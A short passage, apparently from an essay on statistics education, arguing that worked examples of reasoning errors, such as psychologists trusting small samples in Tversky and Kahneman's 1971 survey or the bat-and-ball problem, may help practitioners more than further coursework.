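None of these researchers tested whether training helps people with the analyses they do for a living, such as whether it helps a researcher choose a large enough sample, decide when to stop collecting data or question a result they hoped for. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman surveyed in 1971 knew the statistics and still trusted small samples. Another statistics course might not have helped them, but a worked example of that mistake might have, since one helped people who knew their algebra and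 still answered "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem.
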